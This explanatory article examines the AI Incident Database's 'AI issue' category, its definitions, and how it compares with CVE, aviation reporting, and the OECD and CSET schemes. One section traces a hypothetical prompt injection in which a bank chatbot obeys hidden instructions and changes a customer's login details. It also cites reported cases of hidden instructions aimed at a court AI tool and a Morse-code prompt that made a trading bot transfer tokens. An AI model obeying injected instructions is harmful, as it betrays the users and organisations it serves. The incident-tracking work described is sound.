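# "AI issues" in the AI Incident Database: recording alleged harms before they occur

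## What is an "AI issue", and why did the database add the category?

An AI issue is a type of record in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reports that AI systems harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something. Most of the archive concerns events, such as YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos to children or a bad machine translation leading to a user's arrest. An issue concerns an alleged harm that has not happened yet or may have happened unnoticed. The editors added the category in 2022, two years after the database opened, because their queue had filled with material that described a danger but no event.

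The AIID went public in November 2020. McGregor (2021) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because the field had no collective memory of its failures, and that a searchable archive would supply one. A product manager planning a video recommender for children, for instance, could look up the YouTube Kids case and write requirements to prevent a repeat. Sean McGregor now directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database.

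The archive distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is one source document, such as a news article. An incident ID is a numbered record that summarizes one event and gathers the reports about it. In the archive's first months, the record on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes held 18 reports, and the whole collection held a little over 1,000. The collection had grown to 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), and the numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

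When the project began, no law required anyone to report an AI failure, so its founders relied on cases that the popular or research press had covered. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* cautions that the archive therefore represents "public incidents" and not everything known within the industry. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, assembled most of the first collection by following links that others had saved and reading through Google results. Yoon left out results that were "hypothetical, academic and/or did not cause real harm". That rule was sensible for an archive of failures, but it excluded warnings about harms that had not yet occurred.

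### The backlog of 2022

By late 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports, and the review queue had a backlog of submissions that did not fit any incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a separate category for these submissions. They defined an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and an AI issue as an "alleged harm" by an AI system that "has yet to occur or be ...". The definitions drew partly on parallel work at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that was trying to get its member states to agree on what an AI incident is.

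In a blog post of 9 December 2022, McGregor and colleagues called the incident definition "eventy", meaning that a risk has to turn into a harm before it counts as an incident. They gave three headlines that did not qualify because the risks had not yet caused harm.

- China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges "with 97% accuracy". The editors ruled this out as an incident because the "inevitable harm event" had not happened yet. They did not spell out why it was inevitable, though presumably a system that is wrong 3% of the time will charge innocent people once prosecutors rely on it.
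- Deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of people) presented new risks for relationships that begin online. Here the editors lacked a specific example.
- Slight changes to a street sign could fool machine learning algorithms. The post carried a picture of a stop sign with extra words written on it. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a real road, as far as the editors knew.

The deepfake headline differs from the Chinese prosecutor and stop sign cases, in which no harm had occurred. Someone had probably already used a deepfake to deceive a person they met online, but the article stayed off the incident list because it named no victim.

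McGregor and colleagues argued that if the category were formally defined, people who work on the effects of AI could learn from issues and stop many of them from becoming incidents. By the time of the post, they had made issue reports searchable, alone or together with incidents.

### Reading the definition

"Alleged" means that someone outside the database has made the claim, and the editors do not establish whether it is true. According to the blog post, the choice between incident and issue usually depends on whether someone alleges that the material meets the stricter test for an incident. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) keeps the principle that the database records public allegations and does not judge each one.

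The word "alleged" is a little awkward in the definition of an issue, because others can't check a harm that "has yet to occur" the way they can check an allegation that a car hit a cyclist last Tuesday. The sensible reading is that someone alleges that a system would or could do harm, which makes the allegation a forecast.

The definition sets no minimum likelihood for the harm and no time limit. Elsewhere in the paper, McGregor and colleagues describe issues as notices that an incident is likely unless the people who deploy AI take steps to prevent it, but a harm doesn't have to be likely to be recorded as an issue. The category therefore includes both a Chinese prosecution system whose harm the editors thought inevitable and a trick on road signs that attackers may never use. Readers can't tell from the category alone which warnings deserve attention first.

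The phrase "or be detected" extends the definition to harm that has already happened but that nobody has noticed. For example, a bank's lending model might have turned down qualified applicants for a year without anyone comparing its decisions. McGregor and colleagues describe an issue in the paper's abstract as "a risk of a harm event", which would exclude this case, but the formal definition includes it. An issue report therefore doesn't imply that no one has been hurt yet. The 2022 wording covered only harms, and the 2026 guide adds near harms, which are events that almost caused damage.

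The same paper introduced the incident "variant" to address a separate problem, the number of events. A text generator can produce thousands of similar bad outputs, too many for any team of volunteers or staff to write up individually. A variant is an incident that has the same system and causes as one already in the database, and similar harms. Editors can attach it to the existing record with an extended number. Because variants have already happened, they are a kind of incident and don't affect how the AIID treats warnings.

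### The comparison with software vulnerabilities

Security engineers patch flaws before anyone exploits them, and McGregor and colleagues wanted people who deploy AI to be able to do the same. They modeled the new category on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that numbers known software security flaws so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. As they describe it, CVE separates events from risks. An "exposure" is an event, such as a web server revealing private data, and a "vulnerability" is the known flaw in the server's software. People who run such a server shouldn't have to wait for an exposure before fixing the flaw. An AI issue would correspond to a vulnerability.

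CVE's definitions do not support this. In terminology that its editorial board adopted in August 1999, CVE defined both vulnerabilities and exposures as states of a computing system. A vulnerability is a state that is a problem under practically any security policy, such as a default password. An exposure is a state that is a problem under only some reasonable policies. One example is running "finger", a service that works as advertised but helps an attacker gather information. Neither term covers events such as break-ins or leaks, so CVE has no category that corresponds to the AIID's incidents.

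The entire CVE list consists of weaknesses that may never have hurt anyone. If anything, this makes it a stronger precedent for recording risks, and McGregor had already described CVE in the founding paper as critical infrastructure across all industries. But it offers no precedent for keeping weaknesses and events together.

The bigger difference is what it takes to get onto the list. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, an organisation that assigns CVE numbers should have reasonable evidence that a product contains an exploitable weakness. The organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a number, and has 72 hours to respond if the flaw is already public. The US standards institute, NIST (2022), describes CVE's main purpose as identifying vulnerabilities and tying them to specific versions of code.

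An AI issue needs only an allegation, and it can concern a whole class of tools. Readers of a CVE entry can find out which version of a program to replace, while a report that deepfakes endanger online relationships gives them nothing in particular to fix. The stop-sign research comes closest to a CVE entry because it demonstrated a weakness, but its headline refers to machine learning algorithms in general and not to any product. The comparison therefore supports publishing weaknesses early. It gives much less reason to expect that AI issues, which require only an allegation, will prompt the kind of repair that CVE entries do.

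### The comparison with aviation

McGregor and colleagues took aviation safety databases as a second model. These also have two tiers, accidents and incidents. US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 830.2 Definitions*) define an aircraft accident as an occurrence in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft receives substantial damage. An aircraft incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. McGregor's founding paper gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if it burns them in the process.

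In aviation, accidents and incidents are both events that have happened, such as a fire. The AIID's own incident category, which includes harms and near harms, already covers roughly what aviation divides between the two. An AI issue need not involve any event, so it does not correspond to aviation's lower tier, the incident.

Aviation has a better match for the "AI issue", outside the pair that McGregor and colleagues chose. The Department of the Interior's *OAS Safety Terms & Definitions* lists the "aviation hazard" separately from accidents and incidents. It is any condition, act or set of circumstances that exposes the department to a risk of injury, damage or a degraded mission, so a condition can be a hazard before any aircraft has left the ground. McGregor also seems to distinguish hazards from events. The 2026 slides describe the search for a name for the database's records and dismiss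 "vulnerabilities, threats, hazards" as "Not event-y".

US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of certain serious incidents. These include flight control failures, mid-air collisions and in-flight fires, even if the crew quickly puts the fire out. McGregor and colleagues oversimplified these rules when they wrote that operators must always report accidents but that reporting an incident is voluntary unless an authority compels it. They expected governments to set up similar tiers for AI and to draw the boundary in different places.

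Even with this correction, a regulator can still attach stricter duties to more serious cases. But aviation's duties all start from an event with a date, an aircraft and an operator. A duty to report AI issues would need a different trigger, perhaps the day a company learned of the risk, and the aviation rules don't help in choosing one.

### Disclosing first and classifying later

McGregor and colleagues also considered future laws that would punish companies for failing to disclose AI incidents. A company may be unsure whether its case counts as an incident, and may hesitate to file what looks like a confession. They reasoned that a heading that does not presume an incident would give the company an incentive to disclose first and let others classify the case later. They suggested a waiver of penalties as one possible reward for disclosing.

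Aviation has such a waiver through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which offers confidentiality to people who report safety problems and can spare them a penalty for a violation they reveal. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the report arrives within 10 days of the event, and the reporter has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents or criminal activity get no protection, and staff pass them to the relevant agencies with the reporter's identity attached.

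So rewarding disclosure is workable in principle, but McGregor and colleagues wanted disclosure to come before classification. A pilot who files a report with NASA's ASRS must first judge whether the event was an accident, and loses the protection if that judgment is wrong. An AI scheme that left classification until later would have to offer more protection than ASRS does, and would need rules for a company whose "issue" turns out to be a serious incident.

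The AIID cannot make that promise because it is a public archive with no power to impose or waive penalties. Most of its material also comes from journalists, who are not reporting their own mistakes. The argument may be a good one for a future regulator, but it does little to explain why the AIID needed the category in 2022.

### Facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints

In the paper's one worked example, the AIID had at least nine reports in its queue about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not accepted them as an incident because they were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified someone. Without a second category, the database would exclude the reports entirely, and McGregor and colleagues thought the potential harms were too important to leave out.

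The word "known" matters here because harm can occur without being reported. NPR's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns* (2019) says that AnyVision, the company behind the checkpoint software, advertised a 99.9% identification rate, and that nearly 100,000 Palestinian day labourers crossed checkpoints daily. If that rate held at the gates and all of them used the system, it would fail for about 100 people a day. Many of those failures would only leave a gate shut, but errors probably occurred long before anyone published one. On this reading, the reports belonged among the issues because of the words "or be detected" in the definition.

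McGregor and colleagues also raised the possibility that the AIID could treat the system's mere existence, without any error, as an infringement of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Human rights organisations take this position. According to Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, a system called Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron without their consent and compares them with databases that contain only Palestinians. It automatically enrols new faces, and a person for whom it finds no entry is not allowed to pass. Amnesty regards facial recognition for surveillance as incompatible with human rights. If that is right, the harm happens at every scan, and even perfect accuracy would not reduce it.

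Israeli officials, however, told NPR that the new gates let Palestinians cross very quickly, and many labourers agreed. One recalled two-hour waits under the old arrangements. Someone who accepts this account and thinks security justifies the loss of privacy will find no harm in the system until it makes a mistake.

McGregor and colleagues had a different reason for hesitating over the rights-based view. An event counts as an AIID incident only if it would not have occurred without the AI system, and if Israel removed the cameras, soldiers would still stop people at the checkpoints. This objection is fair for complaints about freedom of movement but much weaker for complaints about privacy, since a soldier who looks at identity cards does not add every passing face to a biometric database.

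The database's editors soon adopted something close to the rights-based view. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 368* gathers ten reports on facial recognition of Palestinians in the West Bank, including the NPR article on checkpoints, and lists Palestinians living there as the harmed party. Most of the reports concern Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that soldiers used to identify people, and the record mentions no misidentification. Schwartz and Lam (2022), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed it among the month's new incidents on 14 November 2022, more than three weeks before the blog post that announced the issue category. Khoa Lam, a co-author of the proposal, edited the record. The paper's web references date from late September, so the checkpoint passage probably predates the filing. The paper does not list its nine reports, so their overlap with the ten is likely but not certain.

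The checkpoint case is a weaker argument for the new category than it looks. Besides labeling it an "issue" or excluding it, the editors could treat surveillance itself as a harm, and they did so for at least part of this material. The AI prosecutor and the stop signs are better examples, because a laboratory demonstration on a road sign is not an event under any theory of harm.

The AI Incident Database later recorded an alleged misidentification in Gaza. Israeli forces detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint on 19 November 2023, and *Incident 659* records this as an error by a facial recognition programme that reportedly combined software from the company Corsight with Google Photos. The editors gave the programme its own record and linked it to the West Bank record as a similar incident. The OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian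 Detentions* (2024) also classes the programme as an incident, partly because it violated rights and harmed the people detained.

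## How do editors decide whether a report is an incident or an issue?

Editors file a report as an incident if the source describes a specific event that an AI system helped cause and that harmed someone or nearly did. If the source describes only a danger, they can file it as an issue. Atherton and McGregor set out this procedure in Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, which is the default for all new work on the database.

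Every source enters the database as a report, and the submission form has a field for "report type". Editors choose "issue" for "a hazard or concern without a qualifying event". If they choose "incident", they search for an existing record of the same event and either attach the report to it or create a new incident ID. An issue has no event to match, so editors skip this step.

### The five questions

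For doubtful cases, the guide has a test of five questions. A source has to pass all of them to support an incident.

1. Is there a specific event? A series of events will do if editors can trace it, but a trend or a general criticism will not.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model can be unknown, as long as the source establishes that AI played a part.
3. Did the AI system help cause the harm?
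4. Did the event cause harm or a credible near harm, and was it more than a nuisance?
5. Is there enough evidence for the main facts?

Fairly minor harms can qualify as incidents, such as a court filing that needed correcting or an unjustified account suspension. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not qualify, unless the outage had a further consequence such as interrupting emergency care. One good source is enough evidence, since the database records allegations. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it.

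To judge causation, editors use what lawyers call a but-for test. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. For example, a scammer could impersonate someone's daughter without cloning her voice, but the deception would be different and probably less convincing.

Taken literally, the but-for test is too broad. Suppose a company gathers employee data for an AI program and exposes it through a mistake in ordinary access controls. Without the AI program there might have been no data to expose, but Atherton and McGregor put this case outside the database's scope because AI was the purpose of the program and no AI component caused the leak.

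Some cases are hard to settle. Atherton's roundup of incidents added between May and July 2026 includes the reported use of ChatGPT in planning a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, that injured three pupils. The attacker might have done much the same without a chatbot. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of problems that came up in editing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) accept that questions about what would have happened otherwise can be impossible to answer. The test includes the word "probably", so editors can make a judgment without proof.

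### Near harm

A near harm counts as an incident. In a near harm, the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm.

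The guide gives no reason for treating the two cases differently when nobody gets hurt in either, but the distinction is sensible. A robot that shuts itself down is working as designed and will probably do so again tomorrow, whereas the nearby worker may not be there to step in. If working safeguards counted as near harms, every automatic stop in a factory could become an incident, and the companies with the most sensitive safeguards would have the most incidents on record.

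The guide defines an "AI system" broadly enough to include human operators and organizational workflows, so it can be unclear whether a person who prevents harm is part of the system. A passing worker is clearly outside it, but a technician whose job is to watch the robot and cut the power looks more like part of it, in which case the rescue was a built-in safeguard working as designed. The same question comes up when a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. Two careful editors could agree on the facts of these cases and still classify them differently.

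The guide also leaves open how to classify the robot that shuts itself down. Editors could reasonably call it an issue, because the safeguard might fail next time.

### From a published weakness to a successful attack

A weakness can move from one category to the other. Suppose researchers publish a paper showing that a certain class of customer-service chatbots will obey instructions hidden in a customer's message. Editors would file the paper as an issue because it demonstrates a hazard that nobody has exploited against a real company.

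An attacker then tries the trick on a particular bank's chatbot to take over a customer's account. The chatbot begins to change the login details, but an employee in the fraud department notices and cancels the change. This is a near harm, and therefore an incident, because there was a real target, the harm was close, and someone outside the chatbot prevented it. If the chatbot had ignored the hidden instructions, editors would probably leave the attempt out, since under the guide, editors should not treat "every blocked probe" as a near harm.

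Finally, another attacker takes over an account. This is an incident involving actual harm, regardless of the fraud department's earlier success.

The database has real cases that resemble the two later stages. Incident 1497 concerns hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labor court, reportedly intended to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In Incident 1556, a user of X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that caused a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

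The guide is a little more permissive about attempted attacks than about robots. It accepts an outside intervention, an independent circumstance or a "failed step" as what prevented the harm. A failed step might be the attacker's own mistake, which is clearly outside the system, or the chatbot's refusal, which resembles the case of the robot that shut itself down.

The original paper remains classified as an issue after the attacks. The guide describes several ways to link one incident to another, but no way to link an incident to an issue that anticipated it. Someone reading about the bank incident would therefore learn of the researchers' warning only if an editor had also attached their paper to the incident as a report.

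### Legal citations and deepfakes

AI tools sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers sometimes cite them. An invented case becomes an incident once it enters "a consequential legal workflow", such as a court filing or advice that a client relies on. For example, on 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, which became Incident 1558. Under the guide, an invented case that a lawyer catches in a private draft normally counts as "a product error or issue".

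This is hard to reconcile with the case of the robot that a worker switched off, because a colleague who spots a fake citation the night before the deadline also prevents a harm that the software would otherwise have caused. The colleague might count as part of the system, since checking drafts is part of a law firm's normal workflow. Or a draft might still be too far from court to count as a near harm. Either explanation would be reasonable, but the first would need a rule about where the system ends, and the second a rule about how close the harm has to be.

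The rule for deepfakes is similar. Making a deceptive video for a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, but circulating one to defraud investors or mislead voters is an incident. Obvious, clearly labeled parody is usually neither. In a scam, the incident can begin when the criminals first use the fake on a target, even if no money changes hands. In Incident 1502, scammers reportedly used real-time deepfake video to impersonate Veriff's chief executive in an attempted fraud over WhatsApp.

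### What an issue lacks

Once editors accept an incident, they write a record with a cautious, past-tense title and a description of about 500 characters. They choose a date from a ranked list of six options, which starts with the day of the event and ends with the publication date of the main source. They also name the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever it harmed. Later they can add responses, such as a recall or a fine.

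The guide lists the AI issue as a core record type but provides no set of fields for it. An issue seems to be a report labeled "issue."

- **Titles.** Editors add words such as "allegedly" to the titles of incidents. A report keeps the headline that its publisher gave it, however alarming or confident.
- **Duplicates.** Ten articles about one crash become ten reports under one incident ID. Ten articles about one weakness remain ten separate reports.
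- **Companies.** The database has a page for each developer, deployer and harmed group, and these pages collect incidents. A company's page therefore wouldn't list warnings about its products that exist only as issues.

The available technical documentation is consistent with this. The README in a public copy of the project's code, AI Incident Database's *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, describes a central database and a public service for querying it. Its sample query retrieves the titles and numbers of reports, and the README doesn't mention a separate record for issues. Such a record could still exist, because the README is an introduction for programmers, not a full schema. Readers can still search for issue reports, as the editors arranged in 2022.

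Issues also seem to have no identifier of their own, beyond the number of each report. The numbering scheme that McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022 covers only incidents and their variants. This is surprising, because they modeled the issue category on CVE, which numbers every weakness it lists.

### Issue or exclusion?

Editors can also reject a submission. Atherton and McGregor say editors should by default exclude several kinds of material, including forecasts, general criticism of a technology, benchmark failures confined to testing, and proof-of-concept attacks that harmed nobody. Much of this material would seem to qualify as issues. The guide's table classes a paper about a theoretical attack as an issue, but the guide soon afterward lists proof-of-concept demonstrations among the exclusions. Excluding forecasts is even stranger, because an issue is an alleged harm that "has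 yet to occur".

On the most charitable reading, the list only keeps material out of the incident collection, so a proof-of-concept attack is not an incident but is still eligible as an issue. The guide adds that an excluded source "may still qualify" if it documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm, meaning that it describes an incident.

The editors probably intended that, but it doesn't solve the problem. The same list includes stories in which AI is only "a funding goal" or a corporate affiliation, and these presumably don't belong in the database at all. According to another part of the guide, editors who find no qualifying event should classify the material as an issue "or leave it outside current scope", but the guide has no rule for choosing between the two.

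If one benchmark study found that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses and another found that a new model is bad at trivia, most editors would presumably file the first as an issue and reject the second. They would have to supply their own reason, because both studies report benchmark failures without consequential use.

In 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that the boundary between incidents and rejected submissions was controversial when there was only one category, and gave the checkpoint reports as their example. Adding the issue category made that boundary easier to manage, but it created another between issues and rejected submissions, for which editors have much less guidance. Counts of issue reports therefore partly reflect the preferences of individual editors.

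Editors could adapt some of the five questions to fix this. They could ask whether a warning concerns an identifiable AI system and whether the evidence supports the alleged danger, since both questions can be answered before any event occurs. To distinguish the medical chatbot from the trivia test, they could also ask whether anyone uses the system, or plans to, in a setting where the failure would matter.

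### Harms spread across many people

Some harms are spread across thousands of people and are visible only in statistics, since they may be impossible to observe in any one person. Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID takes a broad view and indexes such cases as incidents, although they are perhaps the hardest to analyze or compare.

Their main example is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 348*, which alleges that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election to the people most skeptical of the result. *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported the finding. Participants went through a sequence of recommended videos while the researchers observed the recommendations. According to CSMaP's *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users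 Already Skeptical*, skeptics received an average of 12 recommendations for videos about possible fraud, compared with 4 for participants who were not skeptical.

This is good evidence of a difference between groups, but it doesn't identify a recommendation that hurt a particular person, and the difference did not happen on a particular day. Because the record needed a date and a victim, the AI Incident Database dates it to 1 November 2020 and lists "YouTube users skeptical of US election results" as the harmed party. Paeth and colleagues, however, think it is unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed the people who received them. They see the danger as one to society, at least for those who regard polarized political discourse as a harm in itself.

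Under the 2026 guide, a similar study would probably become an issue. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use that category if a source presents only "aggregate risk or statistical disparity without identifiable events", or if a study reports a pattern but no individual cases, until someone can identify the underlying incidents. Both co-wrote the paper by Paeth and colleagues, so this looks more like a change of practice than a dispute. By default, the new guide applies only to new records and those under active revision, so Incident 348 can remain an incident.

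Under the change, society can still be the harmed party in an incident, and the guide has a tag for harm to "epistemic integrity", the ability of an audience or institution to know and verify things. But editors now need a bounded deployment with decisions or transactions that they can trace. Incident 1559, for example, concerns pricing software that allegedly helped California gas stations coordinate higher prices. The cost is spread across many drivers, but each bought fuel at a specific pump on a specific date.

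The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would qualify as an incident under either approach. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it difficult to say when the incident began or ended, but it is easy to identify people it harmed.

Hiring software is harder to classify. Under the guide, a report can be an incident if an identifiable "cohort" has been through a consequential decision, and "women job applicants" is listed as a possible harmed group. Suppose an audit of a company's real hiring decisions finds that its software rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Under the cohort rule, this would be an incident, but under the rule on statistical disparities it might be an issue, because nobody can tell which rejections were unfair. Incident seems the better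 classification because real applicants lost opportunities. If the auditors had used invented résumés, the report would naturally be classified as an issue.

Classifying statistical harms as issues can obscure harm that has already happened. The word "issue" suggests a future harm, and the guide describes an issue as a hazard or "potential harm". But a statistical disparity can be strong evidence that a system has already hurt people whom nobody can name. The definition allows for this with the words "or be detected", but someone who counts only incidents will miss it. Because older cases like Incident 348 are still recorded as incidents, a fall in the number of society-wide incidents after 2026 could simply reflect the new rule.

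### Defaults and unavoidable uncertainty

The editors have a reply to most of these objections. Atherton and McGregor call their rules "defaults", which editors may set aside if following them strictly would make a record inaccurate, hard to understand or unfair to the evidence. McGregor (2026) also writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years the database "still constantly refines" how it decides what to include. The wider field had no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

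Paeth and colleagues add that no set of rules would remove all uncertainty. Editors rely on public sources, which often leave out how a system worked or how many people it affected. Companies know more, but they may not have kept the relevant logs, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. People also interpret the same material differently. When annotators applied CSET's harm taxonomy to the database, better definitions and examples reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues point out that reporting systems in aviation and cybersecurity are useful despite similar problems.

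This is a good defense of the but-for test and of the difficult near-harm cases, where the editor lacks a fact or has to make a close judgment. It is much weaker for deciding whether to record a report as an issue or exclude it. An editor reading a proof-of-concept paper may know exactly what the researchers did and that they harmed nobody, and still not know whether the paper belongs in the database.

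Flexible rules also work better if editors record how they used them. Under the guide, editors should add a brief note when departing from the defaults affects something such as a record's date or boundary. But the field for these notes belongs to the incident ID, so the guide provides no obvious place to explain why a report became an issue.

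## How does an issue differ from a hazard or a near miss?

The terms differ mainly in whether they cover near misses, in which an AI system almost causes harm. The AIID records a near miss as an incident and uses "issue" only for warnings without a qualifying event. Two other schemes group near misses with warnings because no one has been harmed in either case. The OECD calls this combined category a "hazard". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that built a harm taxonomy for the AIID, calls it a "harm issue".

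### Plausible harm and reasonably probable harm

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, repeat both definitions, which cover the same four kinds of harm:

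- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The word "circumstance" means a flaw can count as a hazard before anything has happened. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include near misses and can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model.

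They don't say how likely an outcome must be to count as plausible. They describe risk as a combination of probability and severity but rank hazards by severity alone. A "serious" hazard is one that could plausibly lead to something like a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, so a system with a one-in-ten chance of killing someone and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance could both be serious hazards.

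CSET published its scheme in July 2023, after its staff had spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines a harm issue as a case in which no harm occurred but there was a "reasonable probability" that it could have. One example is the "snow-blindness" of self-driving cars, whose sensors and software detect lanes and obstacles less well in bad weather. Developers can find this problem in testing, before it hurts anyone.

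The "reasonable probability" test is probably close to the plausibility test in practice. It sounds stricter, since an unlikely outcome can still be plausible, but Hoffmann and Frase give no figure either, and they also describe harm issues as cases where harm "could plausibly occur in the future".

The AIID's definition of an issue has no such test and requires only an allegation. A far-fetched warning could meet this definition but fail the other two, although editors may still leave the warning out for other reasons.

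CSET also separates near misses from other harm issues. Its taxonomy for the AIID defines a near miss as a case where only randomness, luck or an "atypical intervention" prevented harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue but not a near miss.

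The AIID might classify all three versions as incidents. Atherton and McGregor list an "unsafe maneuver" among the driving events that ordinarily count as incidents, and Paeth and colleagues cite a record about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of near harm. At least for cars, the AIID's "near harm" seems broader than CSET's "near miss".

### A voice-cloning scam

Suppose a scammer clones the voice of someone's relative and asks for money, but a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers it. Atherton and McGregor give this as an example of near harm, provided that a source documents the chain of events and the intervention. The OECD and CSET have not classified this case, but their definitions make the classification fairly clear if the only harm considered is the loss of money.

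| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Near harm, and so an incident | Someone outside the AI system prevented a loss that was about to happen |
| OECD | Hazard | The victim kept the money but could plausibly have lost it |
| CSET | Near miss, a kind of harm issue | The loss was imminent and an intervention prevented it |

The CSET answer is a little less certain than it appears in the table. Many banks train their staff to spot scams, so the intervention might not be "atypical". The case would still be a harm issue, because the victim could easily have lost the money.

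The OECD's public monitor includes similar cases. In one, a scammer used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man in Miaoli, Taiwan, for money for funeral expenses. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fakes and stopped him from losing anything. In another, a person in Naples used AI to forge bank transfer documents to avoid paying municipal fines, but the local police uncovered the attempt.

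An OECD incident can also be only an issue under the AIID's rules, so the AIID's incidents are not simply the OECD's incidents plus some near misses. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used for Fraudulent Scams* (2024) summarises a warning from Starling Bank, a British bank, that fraudsters can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. In a survey, more than a quarter of respondents said such scams had targeted them in the past year. The entry's explanation classifies this as "realized harm" because the article describes actual scams. Under the AIID's 2026 guide, the same article would probably be an issue because it reports a pattern without identifying a particular scam.

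### How the OECD's monitor identifies hazards

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on news coverage and automated classification. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI.

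Since November 2024, language models have sorted the events. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The same procedure then classifies each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If the summary is classified as an incident but two of the event's three articles are classified as hazards, the event is labelled a hazard.

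This makes the label depend partly on how journalists cover a story. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, one local newspaper reports the injury, and two national newspapers ask whether such robots are safe. The majority label could then come from the two general articles, even though the third describes a harm. The methodology also gives no rule beyond the definition itself for deciding what is plausible, so the test amounts to a language model's judgment of a news story.

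A hazard that no journalist has written about will not appear. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents and hazards directly, using the common reporting framework that Perset and colleagues published in March 2025. Seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory, including severity, which can be hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other".

The date and country are optional, which suits a danger that has not yet led to an event. But there is no separate option for a near miss, so a company reporting the foiled voice-cloning scam would choose "hazard", as would a researcher reporting that voice cloning is easy. Either could explain the difference in the description, but anyone counting the answers would see two hazards.

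The OECD has also added "Hazards" to the monitor's name. Perset and colleagues still called it the AI Incidents Monitor in March 2025, although it already tracked hazards.

### Comparing the counts

Counts of "incidents" from these schemes are not comparable until someone reclassifies the near misses. This is hard with the AIID because its records have a single field for "harmed or nearly harmed parties", so users can't filter out the near harms. CSET's annotations help, but in September 2024 they covered only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

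In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards has since passed 19,000.

Near misses can't explain this gap, because moving them out of the AIID's incidents would make its total even smaller. Mengesha and colleagues point instead to how the two collections work. People submit reports to the AIID and human editors group them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same event is likely to become a separate entry. It also picks up articles that combine several cases or discuss a general trend.

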